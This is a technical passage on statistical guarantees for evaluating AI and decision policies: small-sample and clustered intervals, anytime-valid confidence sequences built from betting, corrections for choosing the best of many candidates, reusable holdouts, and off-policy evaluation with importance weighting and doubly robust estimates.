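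*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach. The theorem covers any score with a finite variance, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the score's range, and the formula extends easily to comparisons between models and to related groups of questions. The approach is also fairly accurate with 1,000 cases. A lower bound that should be too high in only 5% of tests is too high in about 6% if the true success rate is 0.8, and in nearly 7% if it is 0.99.

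With few cases, the errors are much larger. Suppose an adviser with a true success rate of 0.95 handles 30 cases. It succeeds in all 30 about 21% of the time, and the sample standard deviation is then zero, so the method gives a lower bound of 100%. The bound is therefore wrong about 21% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that small tests of this kind are increasingly common because questions that require expert knowledge are expensive to write. They simulated 80,000 data sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept that the approximation works for thousands of questions, but the number needed depends on the evaluation and is hard to know beforehand. They see little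 reason to take the risk when better methods are just as easy to use.

The *bootstrap* is a popular alternative. It draws many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, offers the bootstrap because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The bootstrap also works for measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages.

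The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because resampling 30 successes can only produce successes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and found that the normal approximation and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident below 100 cases and advises against using them for samples that small.

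Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval for success-or-failure scores. It also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when every case succeeds. Its lower bounds for 800 and 990 successes are 0.778 and 0.983, which match Clopper-Pearson's to three decimals. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumed distribution of accuracies and update it with the results. They consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious because its true error rate is often well below the nominal one.

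GS and colleagues prefer Clopper-Pearson for exactly that caution, because its error rate never exceeds δ at any sample size or success rate. The two sides want different things from an interval. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage averaged over many possible accuracies, which is reasonable for someone who reports hundreds of benchmark results. (In their main simulation, the true accuracies also came from the same distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. With other distributions it generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.)

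A method with a good average error rate can have a higher one for the particular adviser being tested. With 30 successes in 30 cases, the Wilson lower bound is 0.917 and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.905. An adviser with a true success rate just under 0.917 gets a perfect score in 7.5% of tests, and each time Wilson's bound exceeds the true rate. A certificate must have an error rate of at most δ for every adviser, so Clopper-Pearson is the better choice. At 1,000 cases, using it instead of Wilson lowers the two example bounds by less than 0.001.

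### Cases that share a cause

Patients from the same clinic, or questions about the same passage, are not independent, so each additional one provides less information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two cases from the same source. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. For 1,000 patients from 50 clinics, 20 from each, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.95. The sample is then worth about 510 independent patients.

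*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects scores on a benchmark that generates school mathematics problems by changing the details in templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's average score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so in the second case nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same project are less strongly correlated in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, but 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

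Other evaluations show losses of similar size. Miller computed *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation within groups, for a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error was three times the one that assumed independence, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests language models that play the same games repeatedly. Resampling whole groups of related trials gave intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as treating the trials as independent, which is equivalent to having about one-seventeenth as many independent trials.

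Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Miller considers a test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions then estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 250 single answers to different questions, and repeating the same 100 questions more times can't raise that equivalent above 300.

Corrections that estimate the correlation from the test itself need many groups. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from a single project, resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Estimating the correlation ρ from earlier results and widening the intervals to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98% across the concentrated samples. This worked for average scores but not for the chance of at least one correct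 answer in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%.

A verifier can get a guarantee without estimating ρ by treating each group's average as a single score. If the 50 clinics are a random sample and the adviser succeeds with 80% of patients overall, the sharper Hoeffding form with n = 50 gives a lower bound of 0.64. A normal approximation that assumes ρ = 0.05 gives 0.77. The guaranteed bound is much lower because it holds for any correlation within a clinic, even if all 20 patients have the same outcome. The verifier can raise the bound by sampling more clinics and testing fewer patients at each. With one patient from each of 1,000 clinics, the cases are independent and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.778 again.

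### The budget of a certification study

GS and colleagues applied these bounds to controllers trained by trial and error for simulated robots. They tested four policies in each of three environments. An episode counted as a failure if the robot missed its goal or exceeded a safety limit. A policy passed only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

Each combination of policy and noise setting ran for 10,000 episodes. Each type of noise had nine settings, so testing one policy against it took 90,000 episodes. For all nine bounds to hold with 90% confidence, each had an error rate of about 1.1%, one-ninth of the 10% allowed in total. At this error rate, a policy can pass with at most about 450 failures in its 10,000 episodes.

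Without noise, only two of the 12 policies passed. One rejected policy failed in 460 episodes, a rate of 4.6%, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. It might have passed with more episodes, although certifying a policy this close to the threshold takes many.

GS and colleagues also calculated the fewest episodes needed to certify, at 90% confidence, a failure rate of at most 5% in a single setting. The minimum is 45 if no episodes fail, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail. They suggest starting small and adding episodes only while certification still looks possible. That could avoid most of the planned episodes for very good policies, but the Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes a number of episodes chosen in advance. A verifier who checks the bound after every batch and stops at the first pass will exceed the stated error rate unless the method corrects for the repeated checks.

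The study's bounds on average reward were much less useful, because Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of possible scores. In one environment, the only policy that passed earned an average reward of about 22, but its lower bound was −278. A margin of 300 with 10,000 episodes implies an assumed range of about 20,000 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take 90,000 times as many episodes, or 900 million. With the original 10,000 episodes, an empirical Bernstein bound would reduce the margin to a little over 24 points if rewards varied little between episodes, but the lower bound would still be below zero. A narrower assumed range would help far more, if the evaluator can justify it from the environment's rules rather than from the sampled rewards.

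## Checking results early and choosing among candidates

All the bounds so far assume that the verifier chooses one policy and the number of cases before seeing any outcomes. In practice, people check results as they arrive and stop when they like them, or they test several policies and report the best. Either habit can make a 95% bound wrong far more than 5% of the time, even if every recorded outcome is correct.

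### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a clinic plans 1,000 cases but computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 100, intending to stop as soon as one looks good enough. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the ten intervals were independent, the chance that at least one misses would be about 40%. Because they share many of the same cases, the chance is lower, about 19%. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) credits Peter Armitage and colleagues with describing this growth in the error rate in 1969.

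With enough checks, an ordinary 95% interval is certain to miss the true value at some point. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample average of n cases repeatedly strays from the true value by about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, however long the test runs. At 1,000 cases this is 1.97, already slightly more than the interval's 1.96, and it grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that at 10^80 cases, roughly the number of atoms in the universe, it is only 3.2. An interval therefore needs to be only moderately wider to stay valid however often the clinic checks it.

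A *confidence sequence* is a series of such intervals or bounds, one for each number of cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are correct at once, so the verifier can stop at any time and for any reason.

### Betting against a value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build confidence sequences from an imaginary betting game. To get a lower bound, pick a candidate value m and let a bettor wager that the adviser's true value V is higher. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each case, the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/m, using only the outcomes of earlier cases. When the case produces a score X, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

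1 + λ(X − m).

Scores above m make money and scores below m lose it. The limit on λ ensures that the wealth never falls below zero.

The table follows two bettors, each with a stake of 1, through five cases. One bets against the candidate 0.5, where a success multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a failure halves it. The other bets against 0.8, where the factors are 1.2 and 0.2.

| Case | Outcome | Wealth against 0.5 | Wealth against 0.8 |
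|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Success | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Success | 1.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | Success | 2.53 | 0.41 |

If the adviser's true value is 0.8, the game against 0.8 is fair, because the average factor is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Whatever the stakes, the bettor's expected wealth after the next case equals the present wealth. A process with this property is a *martingale*. The game against 0.5 favours the bettor, with an average factor of 1.3. If the pattern in the table kept repeating, that bettor's wealth would pass 20 at the 16th case.

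*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits the probability of ever reaching a given wealth in a fair game. For example, a bettor might start with 1, never go into debt, and quit on reaching 20. Quitting keeps the game fair, so the bettor's expected wealth is still 1 at every later time. Because the wealth is never negative, 20 times the probability of having reached 20 can't exceed 1. The bettor therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ from a starting wealth of 1 is at most δ.

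The verifier runs a separate game for every candidate value between 0 and 1, using the same outcomes, and rejects each candidate once the wealth against it reaches 1/δ. The lower bound is the smallest candidate not yet rejected. It can exceed V only if the wealth against V has reached 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. After the 16 cases above, with a stake of 1 in every game, the bound is about 0.51. To get an upper bound too, the bettor divides the initial wealth between betting on higher values and betting on lower ones.

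The proof doesn't require independent cases. It needs only the expected value of each new score, given all the earlier ones, to equal V.

### Choosing the stakes

The guarantee holds for any stakes, but poorly chosen stakes give weak bounds. Suppose again that the true value is 0.8. Against the candidate 0.75, a bettor with a stake of 1 loses 39% of their wealth over four successes and one failure, even though each bet has a positive expected gain. With a stake of 0.27, the bettor gains 3.6% over the same five cases. This is the best stake for a bettor who knows that the true value is 0.8, and it makes the logarithm of the wealth grow by the relative entropy kl(0.8, 0.75) per case on average. This bettor rejects 0.75 after about 430 cases on average. With Clopper-Pearson, the verifier had to plan for 750 cases to have a 95% chance of rejecting it.

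Real bettors have to learn the best stake from the outcomes. One of the rules that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas propose sets it to

λ = (average so far − m) / (variance so far + (average so far − m)²),

with a cap to avoid ruin. The bettor thus stakes more when the average is well above the candidate, provided the scores don't vary too much. Another option is to divide the initial wealth among many constant stakes and add up the results. For 800 successes in 1,000 cases, a bettor who spreads the wealth evenly over all the success rates above each candidate gets a lower bound of 0.758, compared with 0.778 from Clopper-Pearson. The difference of 0.02 is the price of being free to stop at any time.

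### The price of continuous checking

Betting also produces narrower confidence sequences than older methods. A sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of about 0.057 at 1,000 cases, compared with 0.039 for the ordinary Hoeffding bound. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting made little difference for fair coin tosses and helped most when scores varied little and clustered near one end of the range. Their recommended version took a quarter of a second to process 1,000 outcomes on a laptop, while the slowest version took more than three minutes.

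*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) reports its own comparison on simulated scores with an average of 0.25. Betting gave narrower intervals than empirical Bernstein for the first 3,000 cases, after which the two were about equal. Betting also beat a bootstrap that divided the error rate among ten stages of the test, but only after about 1,500 cases.

A verifier who knows in advance when the checks will happen can use a smaller margin. For ten planned checks, dividing δ by ten gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.051 at 1,000 cases. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, allow continuous checking but only within a fixed window, for example from 100 to 1,000 cases. Their intervals are narrower than those of comparable sequences that must stay valid indefinitely, and the verifier can choose where in the window they are narrowest. But the intervals rely on a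 normal approximation.

### Betting on logged decisions

The same game works with records of another policy's decisions. Multiplying each recorded outcome by its importance weight, which the next section explains, gives a weighted score whose expected value is the target policy's value. Weighted scores can be very large but never negative, so a bettor who wagers on higher values still can't go bankrupt. The verifier can therefore get a lower bound without knowing the largest possible weight.

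Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, use this for what they call "gated deployment". The current policy keeps making all the decisions while a confidence sequence tracks how much better or worse a new one would do. The operator switches once the lower bound on the improvement rises above zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the new policy was better by about 0.17, and the sequence established an improvement at 99% confidence after 657 logged decisions. A direct comparison needed only 440 decisions, but the new policy had to make half of them, and it could have been worse than the current one.

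Many systems keep learning while they collect data, so the logging policy changes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the game stays fair if each weight uses the logging policy's probability for the action at the time it was chosen. The logging policy must have some chance of choosing every action the target policy might take, which rules out algorithms that choose their next action deterministically from past data. Earlier actions also must not affect later patients or their outcomes.

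The betting version assumes that the target policy's value stays constant. When Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an abrupt change after 1,000 cases, the betting intervals no longer contained the running average of the policy's value. They provide another confidence sequence, based on empirical Bernstein bounds, that tracks this average however the value changes.

### Reporting the best of many

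Selection can mislead even when every test has a fixed size. Suppose a vendor tests 20 policies on 100 cases each, and all of them have a true value of 0.5. The best policy will typically succeed in about 59 cases, which puts its 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound just above the true value. At least one of the 20 policies will do this well about 60% of the time, so a vendor who reports only the best one will publish a false bound that often.

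Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the final version's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found in simulations that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site confirmed that submitting several models can give an advantage even when they are identical.

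The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, just as for several claims about one adviser. With an error rate of 0.0025 each, all 20 bounds hold together with 95% confidence, including the winner's. In the example above, a policy would now need 65 successes to get a bound above 0.5, and the chance that any of the 20 does so is about 3.5%. The Hoeffding count for a given margin doubles, from ln(20) / (2ε²) to ln(400) / (2ε²). For 1,000 candidates it is only 3.3 times the original count. Each candidate needs this many cases, so the total is no larger only if the same cases can test every candidate, as with questions whose answers are known.

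Dividing δ works no matter how similar the candidates are, but it is too cautious when they tend to fail on the same cases, because near-copies offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) use 27 versions as their reference, the number Meta reportedly tested before releasing Llama 4. They calculate that 27 versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated.

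An outsider usually knows neither the correlation nor the number of versions. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a provider could have tried with the published lead still statistically supported. One model's lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard would lose that support if the provider had tried as few as three. Of 394 claims that a model beat the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked support even without correction for selection, because the leads were too small.

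A verifier can also save tests by dropping weak candidates early. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) predict models' scores on untested questions and use real scores to correct the predictions. Their method found the best model with up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard adaptive method. Their error bound applies to a model and a number of tests fixed beforehand, so a certificate for the winner still needs a statistical correction or fresh cases.

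### Choosing on one part and certifying on another

The verifier can divide the data instead of dividing δ. Suppose it uses 200 of 1,000 cases to choose a policy and the other 800 to certify it. The choice doesn't depend on the 800 cases, so the full δ applies to a single test. The Hoeffding margin is 0.043 regardless of the number of candidates, compared with 0.055 for testing 20 candidates on all 1,000 cases with a divided δ. With this split, dividing the data gives a smaller margin whenever there are three or more candidates. However, 200 cases may not be enough to identify the best candidate.

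Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this idea into an algorithm that searches for a better policy using records of old ones. The user sets a minimum value and an error rate. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy it considers, it uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give.
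3. Among policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. It computes the real bound for that single policy on the test set, and returns either the policy or "No Solution Found".

With few records, the search tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on the training set but then fails the test. To prevent this, the algorithm can mix the new policy with the old one and choose the proportion by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to check the choice. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%.

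Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of bound on a small grid maze, a simulated car that must climb a hill, and a model of online advertising built from a large company's data. On the car problem, they obtained an improved policy from 900 recorded runs using a guaranteed concentration bound, or from 400 with cross-validation. Bootstrap bounds needed as few as 50 runs but are only approximately valid.

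They also ran the search repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect more data. Each round has its own error rate δ, so over ten rounds at δ = 0.05 the chance of accepting at least one bad policy could reach 50%. A verifier can keep this chance at or below δ over any number of rounds by using error rates of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on in successive rounds.

The version in their experiments kept old test records for later rounds, which weakens the guarantee further. Those records had helped decide which policy to run next, and that policy's data then shaped later candidates. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the bias to be small and the larger test set to help more. Their method wrongly accepted no policies in the maze or the advertising model and fewer than 0.6% on the car problem, against the 5% allowed. These low error rates in three simulated problems don't restore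 the guarantee for other problems.

### Many submissions to one test set

A hidden test set loses its value if developers can submit many times and see their scores. Suppose it has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%. The developer flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.3%, and then answers each question by majority vote. The vote combines the sets' small advantages over chance and scores about 60%. The usual Hoeffding lower bound on accuracy would be 56%, but the developer would still get only about half of any new questions right. With 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 79%.

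Because the final answers depend on the earlier scores, the verifier has to allow for every policy that the developer might have submitted after a different series of scores. Dividing δ by the number of submissions is therefore not enough. A test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so ten scores can form 1,001^10 different series. Dividing δ among all of them multiplies the Hoeffding count by 24. If the verifier reveals only whether each submission passed, there are 2^10 series and the count rises by a factor of 3.3. If testing also ends at the first pass, the developer can reach the eleventh submission only after ten failures. The verifier then has to allow for only 11 possible submissions, and the count rises by a factor of 1.8.

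The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the leak in another way. The developer has a training set, and the verifier keeps a separate holdout set. When the developer asks how well a policy does, the verifier compares its scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the verifier reports the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the verifier reports the holdout score with random noise added. Only these disagreements use up a fixed budget, so a developer who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions. In a simulation with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary holdout set made a classifier look clearly better than chance, while the reusable holdout correctly showed accuracy near 50%.

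The noise and the threshold make each answer less precise, and the verifier must stop answering when the budget runs out. For a final certificate, it is simpler to let developers use the old test set as they like and then test the finished policy once on fresh cases.

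## Using records of another policy's decisions

Testing a policy directly means acting on its recommendations before anyone knows how good they are. Jiang and Li (2016) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this can be expensive, risky, unethical or even illegal. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by using records of decisions already made under another policy. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) give advertising, medical treatment and personalised lessons as examples of areas where such records exist and a bad policy could be costly or dangerous.

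### Weighting a single decision

Suppose a clinic treats each patient with either tablets or an injection, and all patients are alike. The doctors' policy, called the logging policy, was to choose tablets with probability 0.8 and an injection with probability 0.2. The adviser's policy, called the target policy, would reverse these probabilities. The clinic has 1,000 records of the doctors' decisions.

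| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Doctors' probability | Adviser's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 800 | 480 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Injection | 200 | 170 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The doctors succeeded in 65% of cases. To estimate the adviser's success rate, the verifier gives each record an *importance weight*, which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's. The verifier then multiplies each outcome by its weight and averages the results, which gives (480 × 0.25 + 170 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.80. This estimate is correct because tablets work for 60% of patients and injections for 85%, so the adviser's success rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.80.

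The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes one line. In a given situation, let p(a) and q(a) be the probabilities with which the logging and target policies choose action a, and let r(a) be the expected score after that action. The expected weighted score is

Σ p(a) × [q(a) / p(a)] × r(a) = Σ q(a) × r(a),

where the sums run over all actions. The right-hand side is the target policy's expected score in that situation, and averaging over situations gives its value. The probabilities may differ from patient to patient, as long as the verifier knows them. The logging policy must also have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, and its choices must not depend on causes of the outcome that are missing from the records.

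Weighting makes the scores much more variable. Each weighted score in the example is 0, 0.25 or 4, and their variance is 2.11, compared with 0.16 for direct tests of the adviser. The average over the 1,000 records is therefore about as precise as an average over 76 direct tests. Hoeffding's margin is four times as wide as usual because the scores range up to 4, and the lower bound is 0.645, slightly below the doctors' own success rate.

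### Weighting a sequence of decisions

Many policies make several decisions about the same person, and each decision affects what happens next. A *trajectory* is the whole series of situations, actions and outcomes. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each new situation given what came before. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the verifier divides one trajectory probability by the other. The weight is simply

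[q(a₁) / p(a₁)] × [q(a₂) / p(a₂)] × … × [q(a_T) / p(a_T)],

where T is the number of decisions and each probability refers to the situation at that point. The verifier doesn't need to know how patients respond to treatment. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before, with whole trajectories in place of single actions.

If patients visit the clinic twice, one who had two injections gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, and one who had tablets both times gets 0.0625. A common refinement weights each outcome only by the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions can't have affected it. This usually reduces the variance, but the amount of data needed can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains.

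### Capping the weighted scores

An ordinary confidence bound has to allow for the largest possible weighted score, even if no score that large ever occurs. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) avoid this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They first rescale each trajectory's total score, called its *return*, to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns are then never negative and have an average between 0 and 1, but a few may be very large.

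The verifier next counts every weighted return above a chosen cap c as c. As with the investment payoffs earlier, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The capped returns lie between 0 and c, so the verifier can apply the empirical Bernstein bound without knowing how large the weights might get.

Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients have a condition for which the doctors gave injections only once in a thousand cases. Their weights could reach 0.8 / 0.001 = 800, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 records would be 31. Capping the weights at 4 brings the margin back to 0.155 and lowers the expected score by less than 0.007. A cap of 3 would be a mistake because it would also reduce the score of every ordinary patient who recovered after an injection, lowering the average from 0.80 to about 0.63.

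A high cap widens the margin and a low one lowers the average, so the best cap depends on the distribution of weighted returns. The guarantee would no longer hold if the verifier chose the cap using the same records used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one-twentieth of the records and use them to predict the bound that each cap would give on the rest. They pick the cap of at least 1 with the highest predicted bound, then compute the actual bound on the remaining records. Their proof also covers records from several logging policies, whose weighted returns have different distributions but the same mean.

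The betting bounds described earlier also work without a limit on the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions another method, which shrinks large weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off. Its bounds remain valid when the verifier uses them to choose among policies.

### Actions the old policy never took

If the doctors had never given an injection, all 1,000 records would be for tablets, each with a weight of 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. With 600 successes, the average weighted score would be 0.12, although the adviser's true value is 0.80. The records would contain no information about injections, so the calculation would in effect count every injection as a failure.

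Leaving out actions the logging policy never took biases the estimate, but the lower bound is still valid if returns can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues prove that under this condition the omission can only reduce the expected weighted return, so a bound below the reduced value is also below the true one. The clinic would get a correct lower bound, but one under 0.12, which is nearly useless.

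The argument works only if 0 is the worst possible score. If the clinic scored failures as −1 and successes as 0, leaving out the injections would count them all as successes. When scores can be negative, the verifier therefore has to use a known lower limit to choose a constant that brings every score to at least 0, add it to all the scores before weighting them, and subtract it from the final bound. The argument doesn't extend to an upper bound on the value, because leaving out the injections could make that bound too low.

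### The mountain-car and advertising tests

Thomas and colleagues first tried their method on a simplified version of a standard problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 decisions from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate an improved version of it. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. A trajectory can have a weight that large if it repeats an action 20 times and the action is about three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

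| Method | What the bound depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | The chosen cap | 0.154 |
| Anderson | The largest return observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest return possible | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest return possible | −5,831,000 |

The two ordinary bounds are negative, which makes them worthless here, since the value can't be below 0. Anderson's 1969 method in effect replaces the highest returns in the sample with zeros, about 430 of them with this many trajectories. Those few returns made up most of the average, so the bound falls to 0.055. Anderson's method also requires all the records to come from a single logging policy. For the new method, the best cap was around 100, where the range-dependent part of the margin is only about 0.009.

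The second test concerned online advertising. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor and scored 1 for each click. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. Visitors clicked so rarely that most trajectories scored zero.

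With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Thomas and colleagues then added 3 million more trajectories from the old policy, because a gain of less than 1% might not justify the cost of switching. This raised the bound to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million visitors, and all 6 million trajectories together gave a bound of about 0.081. The chance that at least one of these three bounds is false could be as high as 15%.

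Direct testing would have needed far fewer visitors. If clicks are roughly independent, an empirical Bernstein bound would reach 0.077 after about 36,000 visitors had seen the new policy's advertisements. But the website received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so 2 million records were easy to collect, and using them did not require showing anyone the output of an untested policy. The result may also have been slightly lucky. Over ten repetitions, the bounds had a standard deviation of up to 0.002, four times the gap between 0.077 and 0.0765.

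### Self-normalised weights

A simple change makes the estimate much less variable. Instead of dividing the total weighted score by the number of records, the verifier divides it by the sum of the weights:

estimate = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight.

This *self-normalised* estimate always lies between 0 and 1. If the sample happens to contain too many injections, both the numerator and the denominator rise, and much of the error cancels. In the clinic example, the effective variance falls from 2.11 to about 0.43.

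The drawback is that the estimate is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded outcome, whose average is the logging policy's value. The estimate moves towards the target policy's value only as records accumulate. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, warn that this is dangerous with few records if the target policy is worse than the logging policy, because the estimate is then too high. Self-normalising also removes the protection against untried actions. If the doctors had never given an injection, the estimate would be 0.6, the success rate of tablets, even if injections helped nobody and the adviser's true value was 0.12.

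Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound that allows for this bias. They subtract a margin for sampling error, then multiply the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the two policies diverge. With no injections on record, the factor would be about 0.2, reducing the 0.6 to 0.12. The verifier can calculate the factor by simulating the logging policy's choices for the recorded patients, without knowing anything about outcomes.

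The bound needs no limit on the weights, and in experiments it was tighter than the main competing bounds. However, it covers only single decisions and assumes that exactly one action succeeds in each situation. That assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis with one correct answer, but in the clinic some patients might recover with either treatment and others with neither, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

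### Doubly robust estimates

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the outcomes and use the records only to correct the predictions. For a single decision, the *doubly robust* score of a record is

predicted score of the target policy + weight × (observed score − predicted score of the recorded action).

Suppose the clinic predicts a success rate of 0.7 for both treatments. A success after an injection then scores 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.9, and a failure scores 0.7 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.1. The average over the 1,000 records is again 0.80, even though the prediction is wrong for both treatments, because the weighted corrections cancel its errors. The variance falls from 2.11 to 0.48 because the large weights now multiply only the prediction errors. Prediction-powered inference corrects an AI judge's errors in much the same way.

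The table compares 95% lower bounds from 1,000 cases in which the success rates come out exactly.

| Method | Variance per case | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the adviser | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| Plain weights | 2.11 | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.43 | 0.766 | – |
| Doubly robust, predicting 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.764 | 0.706 |

With the doubly robust score, a strict bound shows that the adviser beats the doctors' 0.65, which was not possible with plain weights. But doubly robust scores can be negative, and how negative they can be depends on the largest weight. Capping high scores is therefore not enough, and the verifier must also know an upper limit on the weights.

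Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences of decisions. They apply the same formula at each decision, working backwards from the last, with a prediction of the total score still to come. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, if the predictions come from separate records and the verifier knows the logging probabilities. When the verifier has to estimate those probabilities too, the estimate still approaches the truth as records accumulate if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

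Even perfect predictions can't remove the randomness in patients' responses. In the clinic example, they would lower the variance only from 0.48 to 0.42. Jiang and Li prove that without further assumptions about how situations develop, no unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with perfect predictions. In their mountain-car experiments, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than both plain and self-normalised weights for all four target policies. On a simulated sailing problem, self-normalised weights matched it for two of the four.

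Poor predictions can make doubly robust intervals extremely wide over long sequences. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) computed these intervals with predictions from a neural network. The interval was 5.5 × 10^31 wide for a simulated running robot whose true value was about 1,976, and 7.6 × 10^21 wide for hospital records of potassium treatment, where the true value was about 0.75. The network had not learned to predict accurately in either case. An interval from plain weights on the hospital records was only about 1.2 wide.

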